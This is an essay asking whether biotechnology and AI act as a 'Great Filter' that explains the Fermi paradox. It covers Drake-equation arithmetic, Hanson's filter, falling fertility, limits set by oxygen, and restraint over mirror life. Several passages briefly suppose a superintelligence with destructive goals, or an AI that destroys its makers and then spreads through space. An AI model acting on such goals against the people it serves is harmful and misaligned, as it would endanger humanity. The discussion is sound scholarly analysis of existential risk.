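# Are biotechnology and artificial intelligence a hazard that every intelligent species must pass?

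## The silent sky and the Great Filter

Genetic engineering lets a species rewrite living things, and artificial intelligence may let it build minds that surpass its own. Most writing on the dangers of these technologies concerns humanity alone, but some philosophers and scientists have asked whether they endanger intelligent species in general. On the view that they do, any species that develops science will eventually acquire both technologies, and nearly every species that does is ruined as a result. The view is appealing partly because it would solve an old puzzle in astronomy, which is why we see no other civilisations.

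### The Fermi paradox

Over lunch with fellow physicists in 1950, Enrico Fermi asked where the extraterrestrials were. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2008) explains why their absence is puzzling. The Milky Way holds about 100 billion stars, the observable universe holds about 100 billion galaxies, and many planetary systems are much older than the Sun's. The Galaxy is some 100,000 light years across. A civilisation might build a spacecraft that could land on a planet or moon, mine it, make copies of itself and launch them towards other stars. If the copies travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, they would reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth they would need perhaps twenty million. Evolution on Earth took billions of years to produce humans, so a species with even a modest head start should already be here.

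The conflict between that expectation and the empty sky is the Fermi paradox. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) traces versions of the argument to papers by Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980. In 1983, David Brin called the empty sky the Great Silence.

Radio telescopes have detected no artificial signal, but a civilisation that does not transmit could still exist, and the early searches were very limited. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a 1979 magazine essay, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that astronomers had by then examined fewer than a thousand stars, about a tenth of one per cent of the effort required. The other half of the paradox, the absence of alien colonies, is harder to explain. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Hanson (1998) points out that settlers who had occupied Earth, rebuilt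 the asteroid belt or taken Jupiter apart would have left obvious marks, and that astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see by lifeless processes alone.

Advanced species may prefer to stay at home, but Bostrom replies that a single civilisation that chose to expand would have filled the Galaxy, even if it had first spent fifty thousand years content at home. Sagan thought it premature to conclude that civilisations are few or short-lived, and listed many alternatives, including an ethic of leaving young worlds alone and a loss of wanderlust in beings who no longer die. Haqq-Misra and colleagues also cite models in which settlers spread widely but happen to leave some planets, including Earth, untouched. None of these ideas is absurd, but those that rest on motive must hold for practically every civilisation over millions of years.

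### The Drake equation

In November 1961 a small conference at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, discussed a way of estimating how many civilisations the Galaxy contains at any one time. The method was chiefly the work of the astronomer Frank Drake. It multiplies seven quantities:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, went through them one by one and gave each a value.

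| Factor | Meaning | Sagan's value |
|---|---|---|
| R | stars formed in the Galaxy per year, on average | 10 |
| fp | fraction of stars with planets | 1 |
| ne | planets per system suitable for the origin of life | 1 |
| fl | fraction of those planets on which life begins | 1 |
| fi | fraction of inhabited planets that produce intelligent, tool-using life | 0.1 |
| fc | fraction of those that produce a technical civilisation | 0.1 |
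| L | average lifetime, in years, of a civilisation able and willing to communicate | see below |

The first six factors give the rate at which civilisations appear, which Sagan estimated at one every ten years. Multiplying that rate by their average lifetime in years, L, gives the number alive at once, N, so N = 0.1 L. Sagan considered two extremes for L. If civilisations destroy themselves within a century of learning to communicate, the Galaxy holds fewer than ten. It holds over ten million if they learn to live with themselves, since they would then be unlikely to destroy themselves and could last a hundred million years or more.

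Sagan settled on an average lifetime, L, of ten million years, which makes N about a million. He assumed only that at least a few per cent of civilisations survive, and that these last as long as stars. The average can be long even if most species fail the test, because a few very long-lived civilisations raise it. If nine civilisations in ten die within a century and the tenth lasts a hundred million years, L is still about ten million.

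Hanson also noticed that the factors for life, intelligence and technology are probabilities of reaching the next stage, while L is a length of time. The usual reading of L assumes that a civilisation once gone never returns. A species can drop out of the count without dying out, if it loses interest in radio. Sagan's generous values for the earlier factors were guesses. He assumed that life was almost certain to arise on a suitable planet, which nobody has shown.

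### The Great Filter

Hanson, who circulated his argument in 1996 and revised it in 1998, used the silence to reason about humanity's future. He listed nine steps on the way from a suitable star to visible expansion, meaning spread through space on a scale that present telescopes could notice or that would have reached Earth:

1. the right star system, including organic molecules
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
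3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. a colonisation explosion

The list is not meant to be complete. The full sequence of steps seems not to have occurred around any of the roughly billion trillion stars in the observable past, so the probabilities of the separate steps, multiplied together, must be about one in a billion trillion per star or less. Hanson calls whatever makes this product so small the Great Filter.

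Yet each step taken alone looks passable. Biologists have plausible accounts of how life, cells and brains arose, and believers in technological progress have a plausible account of how a species like humanity goes on to settle the stars. If all these accounts were right, the sky would be full of civilisations. It appears empty, so at least one account must be badly wrong. If the filter is early, then life, complex cells or intelligence almost never arises, and humanity has already passed the unlikely step. If the filter is late, civilisations with science and industry may be common, but almost none of them goes on to settle other star systems. Hanson suspected that most of the filter lies in the biological past. Any discovery that the early steps were easier than thought would suggest that more of the filter lies ahead, which is why Bostrom hopes that probes will find Mars sterile.

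A late filter need not be deadly. If travel between stars were impossible for everyone, the sky would stay empty while civilisations lived on around their own suns, and Hanson notes that humanity's chances of survival would then be good. Collapses like those of Rome and the Maya cities are not severe enough to be a deadly filter, because a delay of a thousand years is trivial on a planet with billions of years to spare. A species could fail a thousand times and still have arrived here long ago. Bostrom concludes that only an existential catastrophe could be a deadly filter. He defines existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential for future development. Applied to any species, the definition covers both extinction and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Because it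 refers to intelligent life originating on a planet and not to one biological species, a species that gave way to flourishing descendants of another kind would not, on that account alone, have suffered an existential catastrophe.

A species that suffers such a catastrophe loses, among other things, the chance to reach technological maturity, which means having nearly all the capabilities that physical law allows a civilisation to gain. Bostrom fears that if the filter lies ahead, humanity will die out before reaching maturity, since it has no reason to think itself luckier than other species at the same stage.

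### Technology as a test

The idea that technology itself might be the danger is older than Hanson's name for the filter. In a 1961 paper in *Science*, the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner argued that technology is driven by the struggle for supremacy and the wish for an easy life. He thought the first led to destruction and the second to physical or mental decay, and he estimated that a technical civilisation lasts 6,500 years on average. He supposed that another technological species could follow on the same planet, and that a habitable planet would produce about four in succession, hundreds of millions of years apart. Sagan noted in 1963 that von Hoerner also expected the first interstellar messages to contain the means of avoiding self-destruction. The debate reached general readers in 1966 through *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, a book by the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii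 that Sagan roughly doubled in length.

Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, named four crises that a technical species must expect: population explosion, self-destruction, genetic degeneration and stagnation. He argued that self-destruction is a danger because new weapons systems replace old ones about every seven years, and each change risks upsetting the balance between rivals. If the risk of war is 10 per cent each time, the cumulative chance of war passes 50 per cent after about 46 years. He expected genetic degeneration to take thousands of years, as harmful mutations accumulate and medicine keeps alive people whom natural selection would have removed. He thought this would force a species into guided breeding, and he worried about who would choose the traits and whether anyone could undo a wrong choice.

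Von Hoerner dated his population crisis to 2026, when the curve that best fitted two thousand years of census figures and estimates reached infinity. The data up to 1970 showed no sign of levelling off, and he believed that only government compulsion could stop the growth. But the growth rate fell within a few years, in most countries without compulsion. This is a reason not to infer the fate of all species from one species' growth curve, and the same caution applies to later versions of the argument.

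Von Hoerner thought that some species survive these crises. He guessed that the survivors become so stable and sober that they have no wish for great projects, and turn to interests that nobody can now predict. This would explain why the sky is silent.

Sagan gave the period of danger its best-known name, "technological adolescence". He argued in a 1979 essay that a single message from space, even an undecodable one, would prove that a civilisation can survive this period. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he imagined the same history on many worlds, where life evolves, intelligence emerges and science brings immense powers. Some civilisations then set limits and pass safely through "the time of perils", while others perish.

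Early versions of this story focused on nuclear weapons. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* by the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shifted the focus to genetics and machine intelligence. Joy quoted Sagan's passage at length and applied it to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He saw two differences between these technologies and nuclear weapons. Engineered organisms and self-copying machines can multiply, while a bomb explodes only once. Small groups might also be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and closely guarded information that nuclear weapons had required. Eight years later, Bostrom connected this worry to Hanson's filter, suggesting that there might be some technology that nearly all advanced civilisations discover and nearly none survive. His list of candidate dangers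 included an engineered pathogen and a superintelligence (an artificial mind far beyond its makers) with destructive goals.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has since taken up the idea. On 26 January 2026, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI (Kahn, 2026). It begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Von Hoerner had expected the first messages from aliens to contain the answer. Amodei wishes that humanity had it, and calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable".

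But many come through a rite of passage, and a hazard that many species survive cannot explain the empty sky, however grave it is. Amodei rates humanity's odds as good if it acts carefully, and denies that disaster from AI is inevitable or even probable on first principles. Sagan also thought that some species pass, and if a few per cent survive, his arithmetic gives a million civilisations in the Galaxy. Hanson's standard for an explanation is far stricter. He calculated that even if nuclear war or ecological collapse spared only one in a million worlds at our stage, most of the Great Filter would still need another explanation.

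So one can accept that technology tests every species and reject the claim that it destroys nearly all of them. Judging whether biotechnology and AI are a hazard of either kind requires evidence from biology, engineering and astronomy. What happens to a species that survives is a separate question. Sagan guessed that survivors would form long-lived communities, while von Hoerner guessed that their communities would stagnate. What humanity should do depends only partly on the answers to these two questions, because an engineered plague that could end human life calls for precautions even if no other species has ever faced one.

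## What a technology must do to count as a Great Filter

A technology can endanger every species that discovers it and still leave plenty of survivors to fill the sky. To explain the silence it has to meet several further conditions, which different writers noticed at different times. Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Nearly all species that reach our stage acquire the technology.
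2. The technology brings nearly all of them to an end.
3. The end is final, so that neither the species nor any successor on its planet recovers.
4. The end comes before visible expansion.
5. The end leaves nothing behind that astronomers elsewhere would notice.
6. Many species reach our stage.

If all six are true, the Galaxy could produce many civilisations and still look lifeless. The technology may be very dangerous even if one is false, but it would not explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

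Bostrom supplied the first two requirements in 2008 and also required the disaster to be terminal. Hanson had made a similar point in 1998, saying that a social collapse would have to leave nothing that could start again.

Hanson also set a condition about timing. A war, he noted, would have to come before a species spread across its solar system, unless the weapons could destroy its sun. An ecological collapse would have to come before the species could outgrow its biology, for instance by continuing as machine intelligence. Once colonies exist around many stars, a disaster at one does not stop the expansion, because settlers from the others can return. The deadly technology must therefore be easier to develop than the technology for spreading out.

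The *Great Filter* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism website, traces the premise about visible remains to Katja Grace, who wrote an undergraduate thesis on the filter in 2010. Her example was an AI that destroys its makers and then spreads through space. *SIA says AI is no big threat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a planet that produced such an AI would have passed the entire filter, since the AI's spread would be as visible as any other colonisation. Hanson applied the same point to swarms of self-copying nanomachines in *Beware Future Filters*, a 2010 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A swarm that spread fast would be visible, so only a slow one could be part of a late filter. The other dangers left on his list were engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, unfriendly aliens and a totalitarian state that ends growth.

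A civilisation might also become conspicuous by dying. *New Uses for the Eschaton* (Centauri Dreams, 2025) describes the astronomer David Kipping's suggestion that the first civilisations we detect may be unstable ones that flare up as they die, much as supernovae are rare but easy to see. Astronomers could easily have missed a flare that lasted a few decades, but they would be less likely to miss permanent damage to stars or planets if a million civilisations had caused it as they died.

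### How strong the filter must be

The more civilisations a late filter has to stop, the stronger it must be. Let n be the number of other civilisations that reached our stage near enough and long enough ago for us to notice if they had expanded. Let s be the chance that any given one of them goes on to expand visibly. If their fates are independent, the chance that none of them expands is (1 − s)^n, which is approximately e^(−ns) for small s. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, also treat the silence as a long series of independent trials that all fail, though their trials start from planets rather than from civilisations at our stage.

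If n is a million, the chance of an empty sky reaches 5 per cent only when ns is about 3 or less, so s can be at most about 3 in a million. A danger that kills 99 per cent of civilisations independently is far too weak. It leaves 10,000 survivors, and if they all expand, the chance of an empty sky is e^(−10,000), which has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point.

The table shows how the requirement changes with n, if the chance of an empty sky is to be at least 5 per cent.

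| Other civilisations that reach our stage (n) | Highest chance of visible expansion for each (s) | Share that must fail to expand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.97% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 99.9997% |

A million civilisations may be too low an estimate. By Sagan's estimates, a new civilisation appears in the Galaxy every ten years, which would make a billion over ten billion years. A late filter would then have to stop all but about three in a billion.

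But n may also be close to zero. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that people expect a crowded universe because they put single figures for highly uncertain quantities into equations like Drake's. When the calculation includes that uncertainty, it gives a large probability of little or no alien life, even with the optimistic estimates in the literature. According to a summary of the paper, this shows only that we could be alone, not that we are. If n is 1 and that civilisation has an even chance of expanding, the sky will be empty half the time, so no late filter is needed to explain an empty sky.

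The figure s covers both surviving the danger and going on to expand, which a civilisation must want to do and be able to do. Other obstacles could therefore stop some of the civilisations that a deadly technology spares. If only one survivor in a thousand ever expanded, a technology that killed 99.7 per cent of a million civilisations would be enough. *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) also allows for several filters of comparable difficulty, some before our stage and some after it. This makes the requirement on any single technology less extreme, but it adds a second unexplained obstacle that must also work nearly everywhere.

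### A shared flaw or separate misfortunes

The formula assumes that each civilisation's chance of survival is independent of the others'. On that assumption, a 99 per cent death rate among a million civilisations still leaves about 10,000 survivors. This no longer holds if all civilisations have the same weakness, because the same hazard could then destroy every one of them.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that every civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of surviving and expanding, independently of the rest, and a 10 per cent chance that a flaw common to all of them dooms every one. The average civilisation then has a 0.9 per cent chance of surviving and expanding, only slightly less than the 1 per cent it would have without the possible flaw. But with a million civilisations, the possible flaw raises the chance that none survives and expands from almost zero to 10 per cent. Anyone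 who believes both that civilisations are numerous and that a late filter stops them should therefore look for a cause that they share.

To act as a Great Filter on civilisations, a hazard must arise from something they all unavoidably share, such as the laws of physics, the logic of competition or the order in which discoveries become possible. It cannot depend on a particular kind of body, government or temperament. Hanson criticised astronomers who thought that every surviving species must have lost its aggression or its desire for growth, because they gave no reason to expect such a change to follow reliably from situations like ours. Technology is a more promising candidate because physics and chemistry are the same everywhere, so a technique that works on one planet should work on another. *How the 'Great Filter' could affect tech advances in space* (Howell, 2014) includes machine intelligence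 and widely available biotechnology among the candidates for a "fundamental technology" of this kind.

All civilisations must share the flaw, but the disaster must happen to each separately. In a passage quoted on the EA Forum, Grace pointed out that the filter cannot be a disaster that destroyed everyone in the observable universe at once, because humanity is still here. The same applies to a disaster that destroyed space itself.

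### Asteroids and exploding stars

Asteroid impacts are a clear example of independent bad luck. According to Wilman and colleagues, an object about 10 kilometres wide, like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs, strikes Earth roughly every 100 million years. Hanson thinks a million years would be ample time for a civilisation like ours to begin expanding, if it ever will. About 99 civilisations in 100 would escape an impact of that size in that time. Objects a kilometre wide arrive about every 100,000 years, often enough to strike most civilisations that take a million years to expand, but such an impact might kill a quarter of the population and leave the rest to rebuild. The hazard is also not universal, since simulations suggest that a planetary system forms an asteroid belt only if it has two giant planets in suitable places.

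Gamma-ray bursts, which are jets of radiation from certain dying stars, come closer to a shared cause. They are lethal over thousands of light years, so one burst could set back life on many planets together. But each jet is only a few degrees wide, so it would take several to sterilise a large region. Wilman and colleagues estimate that a catastrophic burst or supernova affects Earth about once every billion years. At that rate, a species that needed a million years to spread would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of being hit in that time. Bursts were more frequent when the Galaxy was younger, so they more plausibly explain why intelligent life took so long to appear than why it dies after reaching our stage.

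### Nuclear war and climate change

Nuclear war comes closer to being universal, since any species with our physics can learn to split the atom and rivalry between groups is probably not peculiar to humans. It has more trouble meeting the required death rate. *The Great Filter isn't magic either*, an essay on LessWrong, asks whether anyone believes that a civilisation has about a 99.999 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. Each year that humanity passes without such a war makes a figure that high harder to defend.

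A smaller risk could destroy enough civilisations if it recurred. If every civilisation faced a 1 per cent risk of final destruction each year, fewer than one in a million would be left after 1,400 years. For this risk to act as a Great Filter, almost every civilisation would have to keep its weapons, fail to reduce the risk and stay close to home throughout. A few centuries of peace or a few distant colonies would be enough for a civilisation to escape this fate. Hanson thought destruction on that scale was possible but unlikely.

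Climate change raises a similar doubt. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, an extinction-risk researcher whom Howell interviewed, found it extraordinary to suppose that all civilisations would fail politically in such similar ways. The writer Scott Alexander, in a passage quoted on the EA Forum, could not believe that global warming kills 999,999,999 out of every billion civilisations, because occasionally one would reach space before ruining its planet.

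One version of the climate problem does not depend on politics or fossil fuels, because all energy use ends as heat. If human energy use kept growing at 2.6 per cent a year, Wilman and colleagues report, waste heat would begin to warm the planet directly by 2250, whatever the source of the power. Thermodynamics holds on every planet, so civilisations would share this hazard, but it harms only those whose energy use keeps growing on their home planet. A stable population several times larger than today's could live well on 75 gigajoules per person a year, which solar panels on less than a tenth of Earth's land could supply. A civilisation that levelled off in this way might never become visible, so its silence would not be a sign of disaster. But this would explain why the whole sky is silent only if nearly every civilisation made the same choice and kept to it.

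### Collapse and recovery

The end must be final, which rules out collapses like Rome's and perhaps even human extinction. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that the death of every human might be only a delay. Earth should remain habitable for about another 1.5 billion years. Animals with fairly large brains would still exist, and humans evolved from such animals in only a few million years.

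He bases this on a model of evolution in which a planet must complete several very unlikely steps before it becomes uninhabitable. On the few planets that succeed, the steps tend to be fairly evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. If that final gap is 1.5 billion years for Earth, then probably none of the hard steps happened in the last half billion years. A disaster that killed most animals but spared complex cells and sexual reproduction would thus leave the hard steps intact, and life could produce another intelligent species.

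This conclusion is less secure than the case against temporary collapses. Hanson himself reports that many biologists regard human tool use, which has evolved only once, as a very unlikely accident. If they are right, a planet that loses its tool-using species might never produce another. But if Hanson is right, a deadly technology counts as a Great Filter only if it destroys far more than its inventors or destroys each new species that rediscovers it. The second possibility is not absurd, since the technology would be just as easy to find the next time.

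A civilisation could also survive but never spread. Hanson imagines a world government that fears losing control of distant colonists and forbids anyone to leave. Such a government would have to last as long as life in its system did, which he admits is hard to imagine. But he cannot say this is less likely than the death of all life, and he concludes that late filters might come from too much coordination as well as too little.

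### Falling birth rates

*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes a newer candidate, in which civilisations disappear without violence or accident because their members have too few children. Average births per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan fits a curve to the record and extends it until fertility levels off at about 1.35. In this projection, world population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to a billion by 2300 and ten million by 2549, and reaches 10,000 in 3002. If fertility settled at 0.6 instead, the population would reach 10,000 in 2434.

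Dougan expects the same to happen elsewhere, for four reasons. A species that founds a civilisation is already at the top of its food chain, so it does not need many young to make up for losses to predators. Its medicine keeps infants alive, and it learns to control reproduction. As life becomes more comfortable, children also compete with other ways of spending time. This explanation has the right form for a Great Filter because civilisations would share the cause and it would leave nothing conspicuous behind.

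Average fertility can fall while some groups keep growing. Dougan's projection uses a single fertility rate for the whole world, so it leaves out any community that keeps having large families. If 100,000 people increased by 1 per cent a year, their descendants would number a billion in a little over nine centuries. As Hanson argues about evolution in general, a population comes to consist mostly of the descendants of those who reproduced most, whatever its members want. Dougan can reply that fertility has fallen in nearly every society and that no advanced economy has reversed the trend, but this evidence covers only a few decades on one planet. To explain an empty sky, falling fertility must have eventually reached every community on each of a million planets.

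Dougan's 2026 population curve falls to zero. Dougan considers a rebound, in which shrinking populations become poorer and have more children again, and dismisses it for lack of evidence. But there is also no evidence that fertility will stay at 1.35 for a thousand years. Long-range population projections have a poor record. For example, the curve that von Hoerner relied on in 1973 had the human population reaching infinity in 2026.

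Even if the forecast were correct, the end might come too late to stop people from colonising the Galaxy. A billion people would still be alive in 2300, and Hanson thought that small self-copying spacecraft might be possible within a few centuries. Dougan answers that machines will remain tools and stop working when the last of their makers dies, because conscious machines would have colonised the Galaxy and we do not see them. Dougan is therefore using the silence to support one of the assumptions meant to explain it. Dougan also overlooks that a spacecraft does not need to be conscious to copy itself, and that people could launch one long before they died out.

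### Grave risks that explain nothing

Several of these candidates could kill billions of people, but none comes close to explaining why we see no sign of other civilisations. A 10 per cent chance that nuclear war will destroy humanity would be among the most serious political problems. Yet if a million civilisations each ran the same risk, about 900,000 would survive.

Because the chances of passing successive steps multiply, it is natural to measure a danger's share of the filter in factors of ten. In one example, Hanson imagines eleven steps, with nine in biology, one for the right star and planet, and one for not destroying ourselves or permanently banning colonisation. If the chance of passing each is 1 per cent, the chance of passing all eleven is one in 10^22, or twenty-two factors of ten, which is about enough to leave a single civilisation in the observable universe. A danger that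 kills 99 per cent of the species that face it accounts for two of those factors. A danger that kills 10 per cent accounts for about a twentieth of one factor, or 0.2 per cent of the filter. Wilman and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of being destroyed within the next century, and even that risk would account for less than half of one per cent of the filter.

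By the same arithmetic, humanity's prospects could be very poor even if most of the filter is in the past. Hanson calculated in 2010 that if just a tenth of the filter, measured in factors of ten, lies ahead, humanity has less than a 1 per cent chance of ever starting a visible expansion.

*The Great Filter isn't magic either* argues that a study that lowers the estimate of a risk can make that risk a slightly better candidate for the filter. Suppose that the estimated risk of nuclear war is 10 per cent, and that a new study lowers it to 5 per cent by showing that earlier work missed important facts. Another study, with excellent data and several lines of evidence, raises it to 20 per cent. All three figures are far too low for a filter, so nuclear war could be the filter only if the estimates were badly wrong. The missed facts suggest that they might be, while the well-supported 20 per cent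 leaves less room for such an error. By this reasoning, someone who fears a late filter should worry most about dangers that nobody can yet estimate well. The essay gives biotechnology as an example and contrasts it with asteroid impacts, where the estimates are good and fear of a filter should change almost nothing.

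## Would every intelligent species develop biotechnology and AI?

Humanity is the only species at our stage that anyone has observed, so no one can check by observation whether nearly all such species acquire a deadly technology. An argument that they do must rest on reasons that would hold on any inhabited planet. The main reason offered for biotechnology is how evolution works, and the reasons offered for AI are the nature of computation and the rewards of competition.

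### Heredity and disease

The physician Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, argues that every technical species will want to engineer life. An intelligent species must have evolved, and evolution requires a way to pass on the information for building the next generation, with or without DNA. No such process works perfectly, and some of its errors will cause disease. Beings who want to stay alive will look for cures, and will in time learn to alter the faulty processes. Sotos expects them to succeed because genetic processes respond to their surroundings, as when food runs short, and a technical species learns to control its surroundings ever more precisely. This skill is dangerous because anyone who can cure a genetic disease can also cause one.

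The early steps of the argument are hard to dispute. A species that copied its hereditary information without error could not have evolved intelligence, because it would never have changed. A species would also probably want cures if natural selection had favoured creatures that try to survive. It might not need to rewrite genes to prevent disease, since it could breed selectively, as von Hoerner expected, or discard affected embryos. But neither method helps an adult who is already ill, and a species that studied such illnesses for long enough would probably learn how its heredity worked. Some form of biotechnology is therefore likely, though not necessarily one that can destroy a civilisation.

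### Computation and rivalry

The astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, assumes that AI, and later superintelligence, arises naturally early in the history of any technical civilisation. He gives no separate defence of this assumption, but he calls AI largely a problem of computation and information. Computation does not depend on a species' biology, because any machine that can store and combine signals in a sufficiently general way can run the same programs, given enough memory and time. A learning algorithm discovered on another planet would work here unchanged, whereas a gene editor designed for DNA would be useless on a planet where life stored its hereditary information in some other molecule.

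Garrett argues that rivalry tempts governments to put early adoption of AI ahead of safety, because they can see that adopting it quickly gives them an advantage over other countries, particularly in defence. Even if they agreed on comprehensive rules, some would be inclined to bend them, and the research community is so large and scattered that enforcement would be difficult. He expects competing groups in other civilisations to turn AI into a weapon for the same reasons.

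This pressure to develop AI exists only where there are rivals. Natural selection produces competition on any planet, but a species might unite under one government before it builds its first computer. Such a species could still want AI for medicine or to save labour, but it could wait without a rival overtaking it. Rivalry therefore explains why a divided species would find AI hard to refuse, but not how many species are divided.

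### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the "technological completion conjecture", which would cover both technologies. Under this conjecture, a civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

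He reasons that short-term choices about research affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. Suppose a civilisation spends nothing on gene editing for several centuries. Its microscopes, chemistry and computers keep improving for other reasons, until someone achieves gene editing by an indirect route or the direct route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or a civilisation might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though its research continued in other fields. Superintelligence could conceivably be an example of either.

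The conjecture also depends on development continuing, and it might not. For most of human history, technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice, and Bostrom allows that if history ran again there might be no industrial revolution, only a slow trickle of invention. Because a species may have millions of years, even slow progress would be enough for the conjecture, as long as it did not stop permanently.

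Even if the conjecture is true, it is not sufficient for the Great Filter argument. It concerns what a civilisation will be able to do, and Bostrom points out that a civilisation may obtain a capability and never use it. It also doesn't specify the order of discoveries, which matters because a late filter must stop a civilisation before it visibly expands.

### Planets without fire

Some intelligent species may never reach our stage of technology. Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, argue that advanced technology requires air that lets fires burn. Copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at 1,535°C, and early metalworkers reached such temperatures by burning wood and charcoal. Experiments with paper show that nothing burns in the open when oxygen makes up less than about 16 per cent of the air, and that ignition is certain only above 20 per cent. Balbi and Frank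 put the practical minimum at 18 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in Earth's air today.

Animals need less oxygen than furnaces do. Balbi and Frank cite estimates that a creature a millimetre long with a simple circulation needs about 2 per cent oxygen, and one the size of the smallest living mammals about 12 per cent. A planet could therefore have enough oxygen for animals but too little for furnaces. Earth may have been like this for a few tens of millions of years, around 180 to 200 million years ago. If so, a tool-using species living then could not have cast metal. Intelligent creatures living in water would have the same difficulty on any planet.

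A species might also get heat by focusing the light of its star, tapping volcanoes or even finding a natural nuclear reactor. Balbi and Frank accept these possibilities but think burning plants is a much easier way to begin, because plants grow almost everywhere and are portable. Fluorine and chlorine can support combustion too, but they react so readily that they would not build up in a planet's air. The limit of 18 per cent applies to planets like Earth, and a species with millions of years to experiment might find a way around it.

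This is a good objection to the claim that any intelligent species will build AI. It also bears on the premise that many species reach our stage. If oxygen-rich air is rare, or if tool use is an unlikely accident, as many biologists think, then more of the filter comes before our stage and less of it needs to come after. But the objection does not refute the narrower premise that nearly all species *at our stage* acquire the deadly technology, because a species without furnaces never gets that far. The species that do would have fire, metals and industry in common, which makes it more plausible that they go on to make similar discoveries.

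### Refusing a technology

Sotos concedes that "any civilization can walk away from any technology", but he doubts that any would abandon biotechnology, because every species wants cures. Other dangerous technologies, such as nanotechnology, lack this universal appeal. Human attempts at restraint give some idea of how easily a species can refuse a technology.

One example is germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and he received a three-year prison sentence. According to Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026), 70 countries now prohibit the practice by law. In July 2026, Japan's parliament passed a law to prevent such births, as Tuoi Tre News reported in *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited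 'designer babies'* (2026).

This restraint is under growing pressure. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests gene editors on donated human embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift the American ban. One couple who invested in the company and donated embryos want children without the mutation that has caused cancer in the woman's family for generations. Sotos attributes this same motive to every species. The bans rest partly on the argument that editing is unsafe, which will weaken as the tools improve. Hunt reports that researchers in two new studies edited human embryos with unprecedented precision, though serious obstacles remain.

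Countries that ban the creation of gene-edited babies have not given up biotechnology. The United States approved its first gene therapies for sickle cell disease in 2023, and doctors have since treated a baby with a rare and dangerous inherited disorder by editing the baby's genes. The bans cover one use of a capability that humanity already has and continues to develop, so germline editing is a poor counterexample to the premise that every intelligent species would develop biotechnology.

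Mirror life is a better example, because scientists want to avoid acquiring the capability at all. In living things, proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and the main sugars are right-handed. A mirror organism would reverse this handedness, and immune systems and predators might fail to recognise it. The World Health Organization's briefing *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) puts the ability to make one at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

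In December 2024, 38 scientists called on their colleagues not to create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the dangers were not extraordinary. Several of them had once considered creating such an organism a long-term goal, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a National University of Singapore commentary in The Straits Times. A UNESCO committee has since called for a worldwide moratorium. On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. According to a note in the policy, stopping such dangerous research at every American organisation would require further legislation. No binding global ban exists, and existing rules largely do not cover private funding.

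Scientists' restraint on mirror life is impressive, since they agreed to it before anyone had been harmed. But they gave up little. WHO sees few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without a living cell. Mirror life thus lacks the appeal on which Sotos's argument depends, so giving it up does not show that a species could give up medicine.

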